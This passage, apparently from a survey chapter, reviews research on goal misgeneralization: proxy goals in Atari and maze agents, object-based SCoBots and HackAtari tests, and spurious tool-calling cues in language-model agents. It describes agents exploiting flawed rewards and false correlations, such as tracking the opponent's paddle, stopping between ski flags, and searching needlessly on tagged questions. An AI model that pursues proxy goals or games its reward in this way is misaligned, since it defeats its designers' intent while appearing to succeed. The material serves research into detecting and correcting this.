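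The experiment also made the judge's task easier than it might be in practice. The prompts told GPT-4 that the mouse should get the cheese, and the text version of each maze marked the cheese with its own number. A few lines of code could have checked without error whether a path ended at the cheese. GPT-4 was therefore applying a goal that the designer had already stated, rather than working out what the designer wanted. Using a language model this way would be more useful where success is easy to describe but hard to program.

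### Goals stated in words

Instead of using words to produce a reward, a designer can give them directly to the agent. Starace (2023) takes this approach in a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. The agent's policy has the form

π(action | state, instruction)

and its demonstrations include instructions such as "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb". One agent learns many tasks, and goal misgeneralization means that it does better at some other task than at the one in the instruction.

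Starace argues that a reward is a very compressed description of a task, so the same reward can fit many tasks, while the designer can specify the intended one in a sentence. He expects instructions to preserve more of the designer's intention than rewards do for the same amount of effort.

An instruction helps an agent choose among candidate goals only if the agent has learned what the words refer to. If an agent receives the instruction "get the coin" only in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, it can treat those words as a signal to run right. Its training would need other evidence to separate the two meanings, such as levels where "get the coin" and "go to the wall" call for different routes. A language model trained on ordinary text could supply some of the meaning, but the agent would still have to learn that "coin" refers to the yellow disc on the screen.

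In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. studied agents in a simple environment where a designer could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and it was often impossible to explain why they chose one over another. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions. Similarly, the distance from the fork to the cheese helped determine whether Mini et al.'s maze agent went for the cheese or the corner.

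## Agents given objects and named concepts instead of pixels

A designer can also change what information an agent receives. An ordinary CoinRun agent receives only pixels, and its network may never represent the coin separately. An object-based agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. If the designer finds that the agent relies on a misleading object, they can remove that object from the list.

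### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

Most of the work on this approach uses Atari games, and the main example is Pong. Two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A side scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The game controls the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay.

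Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle may be easier to use because the ball flickers.

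To check whether agents did this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Agents trained on pixels then did about as badly as random play, although they could still see the ball.

These agents may have learned the proxy goal of staying level with the opponent's paddle, or they may have learned the intended goal of returning the ball and used the paddle to estimate where the ball was. Making the opponent invisible doesn't show which goal they learned, because an agent can't follow a paddle it can't see, and it also makes the failure look like incompetence. A second altered version, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, is a better test. An agent with the proxy goal should stay level with the motionless paddle, though the score alone doesn't show whether it does.

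### From the screen to a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues built agents that they call Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage where all the information passes through a set of concepts that people have named. The agents work as follows:

1. **Objects.** An extractor turns each frame into a list of objects. Each object has a type, a current and previous position, a height and width, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
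2. **Relations.** Functions written by people calculate relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. **Policy.** A small neural network receives the relations and chooses an action. PPO trains it with the game's reward.
4. **Readable rules.** An algorithm called VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Each branch compares a named quantity with a threshold. In the game Skiing, for example, the agent steers right if its signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.
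5. **Human edit.** A person reads the tree and can remove objects, properties, relations or redundant actions. A new agent then trains with the shorter list.

The relations mostly help the tree-based agents. Without them, these agents did worse on six of nine Atari games, while agents that kept the neural network did significantly worse on only one. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but this is difficult for a tree that compares one quantity at a time.

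### Removing the opponent

In Pong, the tree showed that the agent was comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. Using named concepts made this mistake readable, but did not prevent the agent from learning the false correlation. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With an invisible opponent |
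|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Objects, before the edit | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Objects, with the opponent removed | 17.5 | Still able to play |

Random play scores −20.7 in ordinary Pong. The results with an invisible opponent appear only in a graph, so the table describes them in words. The ordinary scores vary by almost two points between training runs, and the edit changed them by 0.3. Someone looking only at these scores would have noticed neither the problem nor the correction.

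An agent that never receives the opponent's position cannot be affected when the opponent becomes invisible, so part of the result is guaranteed by the design. It is more informative that the agent can score 17.5 using only the ball and its own paddle. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agent can win by hitting steep shots, which the opponent has trouble reaching from any position.

The edit might have failed if the designer had removed only the vertical distance between the paddles and left both positions on the list. The test without relations suggests that the network would probably have calculated the distance by subtracting one paddle's height from the other's.

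Another remedy for Pong was an extra reward for staying level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues introduced it to speed up learning, because an untrained agent rarely wins a point by chance. They observed that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent either.

This difference would matter in CoinRun, which the researchers did not test. "Move right" doesn't depend on any object, so a decision tree could express much of it by choosing "right" wherever no obstacle is near. Removing the end wall from the list would not change this rule. Giving the agent an extra reward for approaching the coin would be more likely to help, but the designer would then be supplying the missing information about the goal.

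Human edits can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the edited agent scored 69.0 and the unedited one 97.1. The edit removed the boxers' previous positions, which the agent may have used to judge their movement, although the paper does not isolate the cause.

In Skiing, the designers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags. Although this reward used sensible, clearly named concepts, the agent learned to stop between the flags. The designers then added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for both the pixel agent and the unedited object agent, and −4,336 for human players.

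### Learning what causes what

A person had to read a tree to find the false link in Pong. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such links automatically. Its program, COMET, tries to learn a causal world model, which describes what makes each object in the game change. In a correct model of Pong, the ball's height affects how the opponent's paddle moves, but the paddle's height does not affect the ball's path unless they touch. An agent that planned with this model would have no reason to use the opponent's paddle to predict where the ball is going.

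COMET has access to the game's internal memory as well as the screen. It builds its model in four stages:

1. It records the screen and the memory during play and extracts the objects from each frame.
2. It looks for formulas that link each object's properties to values in memory. For example, it might find that the ball's height equals some memory value *s* minus 14.
3. It looks for a rule that describes how each of these values changes. If *s* increases by another value *v* at every step, *v* joins the list and COMET looks for its rule too. This continues until there are no new values to explain.
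4. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the formulas and labels the values. It would label *v* "the ball's vertical speed".

The formulas come from symbolic regression, a search through possible equations that favours simple ones which fit the data.

Dillies and colleagues tried COMET on Pong and Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The data came from one episode of human play in each game, or about 8,000 steps. The memory values that COMET found for the objects' properties matched an existing list. The researchers also altered other values to see whether the expected change appeared on the screen. For instance, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to zero, it moved straight up or down.

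However, COMET got the link it was meant to correct wrong, inferring that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The paddle actually moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The two rules nearly always agree in ordinary play, and the search selected the simpler one.

An experiment could distinguish COMET's rule from the real one by placing the ball well above the paddle but moving downwards. COMET's rule predicts that the paddle would move down, when it would actually move up. Dillies and colleagues altered values by hand to check the model, but COMET does not yet run such experiments or correct itself. They leave that to future work, and also suggest that a language model could choose the more plausible rule.

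The paper does not train an agent with the model or measure game scores, so it does not show that COMET makes agents more robust. COMET also could not determine from ordinary CoinRun levels whether the coin or the end of the level brings the reward. It could resolve this by moving the coin and observing when the reward arrives, but that would amount to having a level that separates the coin from the end and still gives the reward.

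### Changing Atari games through their memory

The altered versions of Pong belong to *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), a larger collection introduced with 50 variations of 16 games. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero makes every car black.

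It isn't always obvious which value to change. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step, so HackAtari has to change the other to move the paddle. To make the opponent stand still, HackAtari keeps resetting the paddle to its earlier height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

Agents trained with PPO on pixels from ordinary Pong scored 16.0 in that game and −12.6 in an altered version where the opponent stands still. Agents trained on the altered version from the start scored 18.1. PPO can therefore learn the altered game, so the drop must come from what the first agents had learned. The comparison with people is less useful because they scored −13.7 in ordinary Pong and so had few points to lose. They scored −12.2 in the altered version.

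The same check had a different result in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey and can punch monkeys on the way. In a version with no monkeys or falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained on that version also scored 0. They apparently never found the reward, so the original agents' score of 0 is weak evidence that they had learned a false correlation.

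Kangaroo's reward is also a problem, because punching monkeys earns more than climbing to the joey. An agent that stays on the bottom floor and punches is doing what the reward favours. A SCoBots agent completed the level with an added reward for progress towards the joey. This reward signalled whether to go left or right on each floor, so a person had supplied much of the route.

### Simplified games

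HackAtari later grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests agents on some of these variations, which should be no harder than the original games. It compares agents that receive pixels with several kinds that receive objects. One kind receives a binary mask, an image that marks where the objects are but omits their colours and the background.

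The table shows scores before and after each change. Both kinds of agent trained only on the original games, using PPO.

| Change | Pixels | Binary mask | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Boxing: the player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
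| Freeway: all the cars stop | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 0 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Frostbite: the ice blocks line up and stop moving | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| River Raid: the player may shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | 16,186 → 933 | 7,958 → 1,677 | 2,407 → 13,223 |

The mask almost eliminated the drops caused by colour changes, as expected, because it contains no colours. It also helped a great deal in Pong, even though it still showed the opponent. In the other three games, changes to how the game works caused large drops for both kinds of agent, since knowing where objects are does not teach an agent how to respond when they behave differently, such as when cars stop.

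To compare games with different scoring systems, the study measures performance relative to random play:

change = (gain over random in the altered game − gain over random in the original) / gain over random in the original

Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The pixel agent's gain over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while the mask agent's gain fell 18%, from 39.6 to 32.6.

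SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, at 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people also played, but did much worse after most changes to how a game works. A small percentage drop does not necessarily mean a high score. In River Raid, the mask agent lost a smaller share of its score than the pixel agent, but it had scored only half as much to begin with.

Some pixel agents also coped better than others, so giving an agent objects is not the only way to make it somewhat more robust. IMPALA, which uses a different training algorithm and a more complex network, scored 9 in ordinary Pong and 6 when the opponent stood still. Its average across the altered games stayed above expert human level, although it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

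Giving an agent objects instead of pixels can even make it more fragile. When the two boxers in Boxing switched starting positions, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the mask agent's fell from 96 to −65. The mask agent may have learned rules that work only on one side of the screen. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by describing objects relative to one another instead of by their absolute positions, and tests agents on altered versions of 13 Atari games.

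The 128 people in the study scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, which supports the claim that the altered games are generally not harder. They practised on the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 before trying the altered version, so extra practice may explain some of their improvement, but not the agents' drops. One exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where people did worse in a new maze, perhaps because they were tired or had memorized a safe route.

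### Who supplies the objects

SCoBots and the other object-based agents need someone to decide in advance which objects and properties to include. A good list for one game may be wrong for another. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. A list of objects also describes a maze poorly, because the agent needs to know which routes are open.

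An object list can fail when a new type of object appears. In a table-football task in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives 11 numbers for each object. Five encode its type, and the rest give its position, speed and rotation. If a designer added a sixth type, this encoding would have no place for it, so the agent would receive the object under a wrong label or not at all.

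The published results also depend on unusually good object extraction. SCoBots used OCAtari, which reads objects from the game's memory with almost no mistakes, so a change of colour on the screen could not affect it. An extractor that recognizes objects in images might miss a red ball if it had been trained only on white ones, and the agent would then fail even with a sound policy.

Delfosse and colleagues tested imperfect extraction by hiding each object 5% of the time and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to its position. Agents with neural networks learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents trained with the errors and could learn to allow for them, so the test does not show what happens when an extractor works well in training and then fails in a new environment. The researchers note that replacing OCAtari with a learned extractor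 after training reduces performance.

*JAXtari* (2026) should make such tests easier to run. It rebuilds Atari-style games in code that researchers can edit directly, so they no longer have to search a game's memory for the value to change. It provides both pixels and objects, so they can compare the two kinds of agent on the same change.

Even with perfect extraction, the person reading the rules has to recognize the misleading concept. In Pong this was fairly easy, because a player obviously needs to watch the ball. In CoinRun, a reviewer who didn't already suspect the end wall could easily approve a rule that used the distance to it, since the agent has to cross the level anyway.

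## Spurious cues in language-model agents that use tools

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to act on a feature that merely accompanied the reward. Many of these models work as agents that call tools, writing a web search or a short Python program and reading the result before continuing their answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to call a tool in response to an irrelevant tag in a question.

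They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small, publicly available language model, on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematical questions, where Python helps. In each training run, they attached one tag to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. The tag did not affect whether a question needed a tool.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it had called. The training algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. It makes several attempts at each question (eight in this study) and compares their rewards:

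advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent attempts a tagged factual question eight times. In four attempts it searches the web and succeeds, and in the other four it answers without searching and fails. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the attempts with a search have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The update makes searching more likely after this prompt. But the prompt contains both a factual question and the tag, and the reward does not show which should lead to a search. A fixed tag is also easy to detect, and networks tend to rely on such features.

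### Needless searches on mathematics

After training, Yang and colleagues gave the agents the same mathematical questions with and without the tag. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows how often agents searched the web when their training had paired the tag with factual questions.

| Tag | Test questions | With tag | Without tag | Increase (points) |
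|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Source: WEB_INDEX_742" | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 39.2 |
| "Source: WEB_INDEX_742" | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 19.9 |
| "REFERENCE" | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 20.1 |
| "REFERENCE" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 7.7 |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 9.5 |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 |

The tags raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points in the untrained model and in agents trained without them. The effect in agents trained with the tags therefore came from pairing the tag with factual questions in training.

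Checking only final answers can miss this behaviour. With the web-index tag, the agent searched far more often, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, close to the 84.4% it scored without the tag. Needless calls can do more harm. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that access to tools lowered Gemini 3's accuracy on easy GSM8K questions from 98.0% to 86.5%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching generally improves models' answers to answerable questions but makes them worse at declining unanswerable ones.

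The reward function partly explains the needless searches. Under Langosco and colleagues' check, a high score for unwanted behaviour is a sign of a flawed reward. Here, an agent that searches needlessly but answers correctly earns full reward. Zeng and colleagues found that training on final answers alone increased tool calls by as much as 65%, even without a planted tag. But the flawed reward does not explain why Yang and colleagues' agents searched mainly when the tag was present, a pattern that depended on the correlation in the training data.

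Weakening the correlation reduced the effect. With the answer-marking instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that were factual:

| Share of tagged questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
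| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization, whereas here the shortcut persisted when 20% of tagged questions were mathematical. This is possibly because a CoinRun agent loses reward if it misses a moved coin, while a needless search on a tagged mathematical question may not reduce reward. The threshold is uncertain because the sharp drop between 80% and 70% is based on one training run at each level.

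### Does a shortcut require competence?

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, training an agent with code-like tags on the mathematical questions and testing whether the tags made it call Python on factual ones. The tags were the word "CODE", the header of a cell in a Jupyter notebook (an interactive programming document), and the line that opens a Python script on Unix. The tags had little effect. On the factual questions, the first two changed the rate of Python calls by 0.7 and −0.3 points. The script line raised the rate by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in an agent trained without tags.

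The researchers think the difference arose because a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use reliably. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

There was another possible explanation, since the code-like tags might simply have been poor cues. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues swapped the tags:

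- With code-like tags on the factual questions, the agent learned to search well, but the tags raised searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points.
- With search-like tags on the mathematical questions, the tags raised Python calls on factual questions by at most 2.2 points, less than the 3.2 points in one of the comparison agents trained without tags.

They conclude that competence makes a shortcut possible and that a tag related in meaning to the tool makes it stronger.

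The first condition may be better described as improvement than as "competence". On the untagged test questions, the model got 58.2% of DeepMath right before training and 56.4% after training without tags. On the factual questions, it went from 25.4% to 55.2%. After training it was about equally accurate on both, but only its accuracy on the factual questions had improved. This fits the way GRPO works, because searching became more probable when attempts that searched earned more reward. If calling Python made little difference to the reward, GRPO would not have made it more probable, with or without a tag.

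The study cannot settle this, because it compares only two tools and the agent learned the task for just one of them. Search and Python also differ in other ways, as do factual and mathematical questions. A better test would train the agent on mathematics problems where Python clearly helps until its accuracy rises, then check whether code-like tags trigger Python elsewhere. Yang and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps, about two passes through the 1,000 questions.

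The evidence on whether a tag's meaning matters is also limited, because the researchers chose which tags counted as related to which tool and did not measure how closely they were related. The tag with the largest effect on DeepMath was the answer-marking instruction, which does not obviously concern searching. The researchers classified it as search-like because systems that retrieve documents often use this format.

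There is stronger evidence that the shortcut exists than there is for its explanation. All three search-like tags produced the shortcut on both sets of questions, with effects well above those in the comparison agents. The exact effect sizes are less certain because each condition had a single random seed. The tag with the strongest effect on GSM8K did not have the strongest effect on DeepMath.

### A penalty for unnecessary calls

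Yang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. Whenever the agent calls a tool, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether the call was necessary. The reward becomes

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

A correct answer earns 0.5 after one needless search and 0 after two, the same as a wrong answer with no needless calls. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the agent has no incentive to make extra ones.

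With this penalty, the tags raised searches on mathematics by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K questions was between 91.8% and 92.8%, higher than in the agents trained without tags. Results on tagged DeepMath questions were mixed. With the web-index tag, accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 59.0% for the agent trained without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These tests cannot distinguish an agent that searches only when necessary from one that has stopped searching altogether, because both would do equally well on mathematical questions that never require a search. Yang and colleagues report the remedy's results only on mathematics. They do not report how often the agent searches, or how often it is right, on factual questions after the same training.

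*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested prompts that discourage tool use. The prompts reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and accuracy fell more per call avoided on the hard tasks. A penalty that depends on the question should be more selective than a general instruction, but only if the judge can recognize when a call is necessary.

### What the judge has to know

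The judge supplies the information that the final-answer reward lacks, much as GPT-4 did for the maze agents. Its prompt defines a tool call as necessary only if "a competent model cannot answer the question correctly without using this tool". The judge must therefore already have the intended concept of necessity.

The concept was easy to apply in this experiment. Yang and colleagues cite web search on a mathematical question as an example of an unnecessary call, so penalizing all such searches would have produced much the same result. Real questions are harder to sort because an agent might need to look up a theorem for a mathematical question or do some arithmetic for a factual one.

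Whether a tool call is necessary also depends on the agent. A seven-billion-parameter model may have to look up a fact that a large model can produce without a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) had each model attempt the same questions ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once. The questions that needed a tool differed substantially between models.

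If the judge assumes the agent knows more than it does, it may penalize searches that the agent needs. Suppose searching raises the agent's chance of a correct answer from 25% to 55%, which adds 0.30 to its expected reward. If the judge always calls the search unnecessary, the penalty of 0.5 outweighs this gain, and training will discourage searching. Searching raises the expected reward only if the judge makes this mistake less than 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

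Yang and colleagues do not report how often the judge was right. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that language models are "unreliable judges" of when a tool call is necessary or beneficial. Even GPT-5.5, a much newer model than GPT-5 Nano, made some wasted calls and skipped others it should have made. That study concerns models deciding about their own calls, which may be harder or easier than judging another model's. The tag could also influence the judge, whose prompt includes the original question. Yang and colleagues do not say whether they removed the tag first.

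An alternative is to measure whether a model needs tools on questions with known answers. Zeng and colleagues had a model attempt each training question 1,024 times without tools, then trained it to prefer correct answers that used few calls over correct answers that used too many. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%. They also tried a reward that balances correctness against the number of calls. It reduced calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. Neither experiment included a misleading tag.

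Measuring whether a tool is necessary doesn't depend on a judge's idea of a competent model, but it does require a threshold for how reliable unaided answers must be. Under the ten-attempt rule, a tool counts as necessary if the model fails at least once without it, so a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of being classed as needing the tool.

### Cues in ordinary training

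Yang and colleagues planted their tags, so their study does not show how often such shortcuts arise on their own. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, studied a cue already present in ordinary training data, the names of the available actions. Their agents had learned by imitating recorded runs of stronger models, not by reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced the names with synonyms or meaningless symbols but kept each action's description.

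In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score of the agent AgentLM-14b fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with one kind of new name and to 3.1 with the other. The score of GPT-3.5, which had not been trained on these recordings, rose from 46 to 56.4 and 50.5. Some of the trained agents kept trying to use the old names.

Training could even lower an agent's score when the names changed. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names. With the new names, the trained agent scored 44 and 36, while the untrained one scored 49 and 45. Renaming could also hurt a model without this training. GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with one set of names.

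*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible naturally occurring spurious cue in reinforcement learning. One of the training environments, a grid world called BabyAI, lists the available actions at every step. After a 7-billion-parameter agent was trained in BabyAI, its score on WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues believe that the agent had learned to rely on the list, which WebShop does not provide.

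Their own results make this explanation doubtful. A 3-billion-parameter agent trained in the same environment improved on WebShop from 15.30 to 28.36. The larger agent also improved slightly in two other environments that provide no list. Training an agent in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

The order in which tools are listed can also affect which one a model picks. In one task in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the tools differed only in their names, and four recent models picked the first one listed in 79% to 96% of trials. This need not be a mistake, since the tools were otherwise the same. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the pattern. It would matter if the first tool were usually the right one in training but not in use.

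A designer who knows the cue can vary it, for instance by attaching the tag equally often to both kinds of question. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy that does not require knowing the cue. They added small amounts of irrelevant text to the agent's observations during reinforcement learning, and its performance in unfamiliar environments improved. This method needs no judge, and it may teach agents to ignore text unrelated to the task. But they did not test it on a cue that accompanied the reward. Adding irrelevant text would not break the link between a tag and factual questions if the tag still appeared on all of them.

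### False associations in memory

An agent can also pick up a false association after training if it stores records of its tasks and retrieves them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies this in agents whose weights stay fixed while their memory grows. A false association in memory can persist across tasks. If the agent acts on it, the agent also stores a record of that action, which may appear to confirm the association.

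The paper distinguishes three types:

- **Explicit confounding.** A recorded factor affects both what the agent retrieves and what it should do. In a task that involves heating something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the correct action. It may learn to go there whenever a record mentions one.
- **Unmeasured confounding.** The common cause is missing from the records. For example, a user's unstated preference may influence both what the agent stores and which action is right.
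- **Collider bias.** The rule for storing records creates the association. Suppose an agent stores a task if it succeeded or if it involved an unfamiliar object. Every stored failure then involves an unfamiliar object, so such objects appear to cause failure even if they don't.

To build a benchmark, the researchers divided recordings of household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping into steps. They drew a graph of which events could have caused which, based mainly on their order in time, and then looked for pairs of events that were statistically associated but had no causal path between them in the graph.

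Memory improved accuracy but also made agents rely more on the false associations. The table shows one comparison, using the model Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks. G-Memory stores its records as a network of linked entries.

| | No memory | G-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| Reliance on explicit confounding | 10.6% | 48.3% |
| Reliance on unmeasured confounding | 7.3% | 73.7% |
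| Reliance on collider bias | 15.8% | 41.5% |

The rates without memory are low partly because an agent cannot follow a misleading record it never retrieves. The researchers also chose tasks that trigger these associations, so the rates do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

Their remedy, CAMEL, requires no further training and no extra calls to the language model. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each record's content:

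1. When the agent stores a record, CAMEL subtracts the average embedding of the records from the same step. If two records have embeddings (0.9, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.4), their average is (0.5, 0.4), leaving (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0). The part they share is gone.
2. CAMEL decides whether to store a record by how similar it is to existing ones, without considering whether the task succeeded. This is meant to prevent collider bias.
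3. When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL looks for directions in which embeddings vary more between steps than within them, and treats these as irrelevant to the task. It moves records that depend heavily on such directions down the list.

CAMEL replaces the judge's concept of necessity with a statistical assumption about which information is irrelevant. This assumption can fail if every record from one step concerns the kitchen, because subtracting the average then removes much of the information about location, which a later task may need.

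In the reported results for household tasks with Llama 4, CAMEL raised G-Memory's accuracy from 83.4% to 91.0% and cut its reliance on unmeasured confounding from 57.6% to 38.3%. It also improved every measure for AriGraph, another memory system that links its records, on all four kinds of task.

However, the improvements are strangely uniform. Reliance on unmeasured confounding fell by exactly 19.3 percentage points in all eight combinations of these two memory systems and four kinds of task, although the starting rates ranged from 39.5% to 81.7%. Reliance on explicit confounding fell by exactly 19.0 points in seven of the eight, and reliance on collider bias fell by exactly 18.4 points in seven. Results from separate experiments would normally vary much more, and the paper's discussion does not explain the pattern. The size of CAMEL's effect therefore needs independent confirmation.
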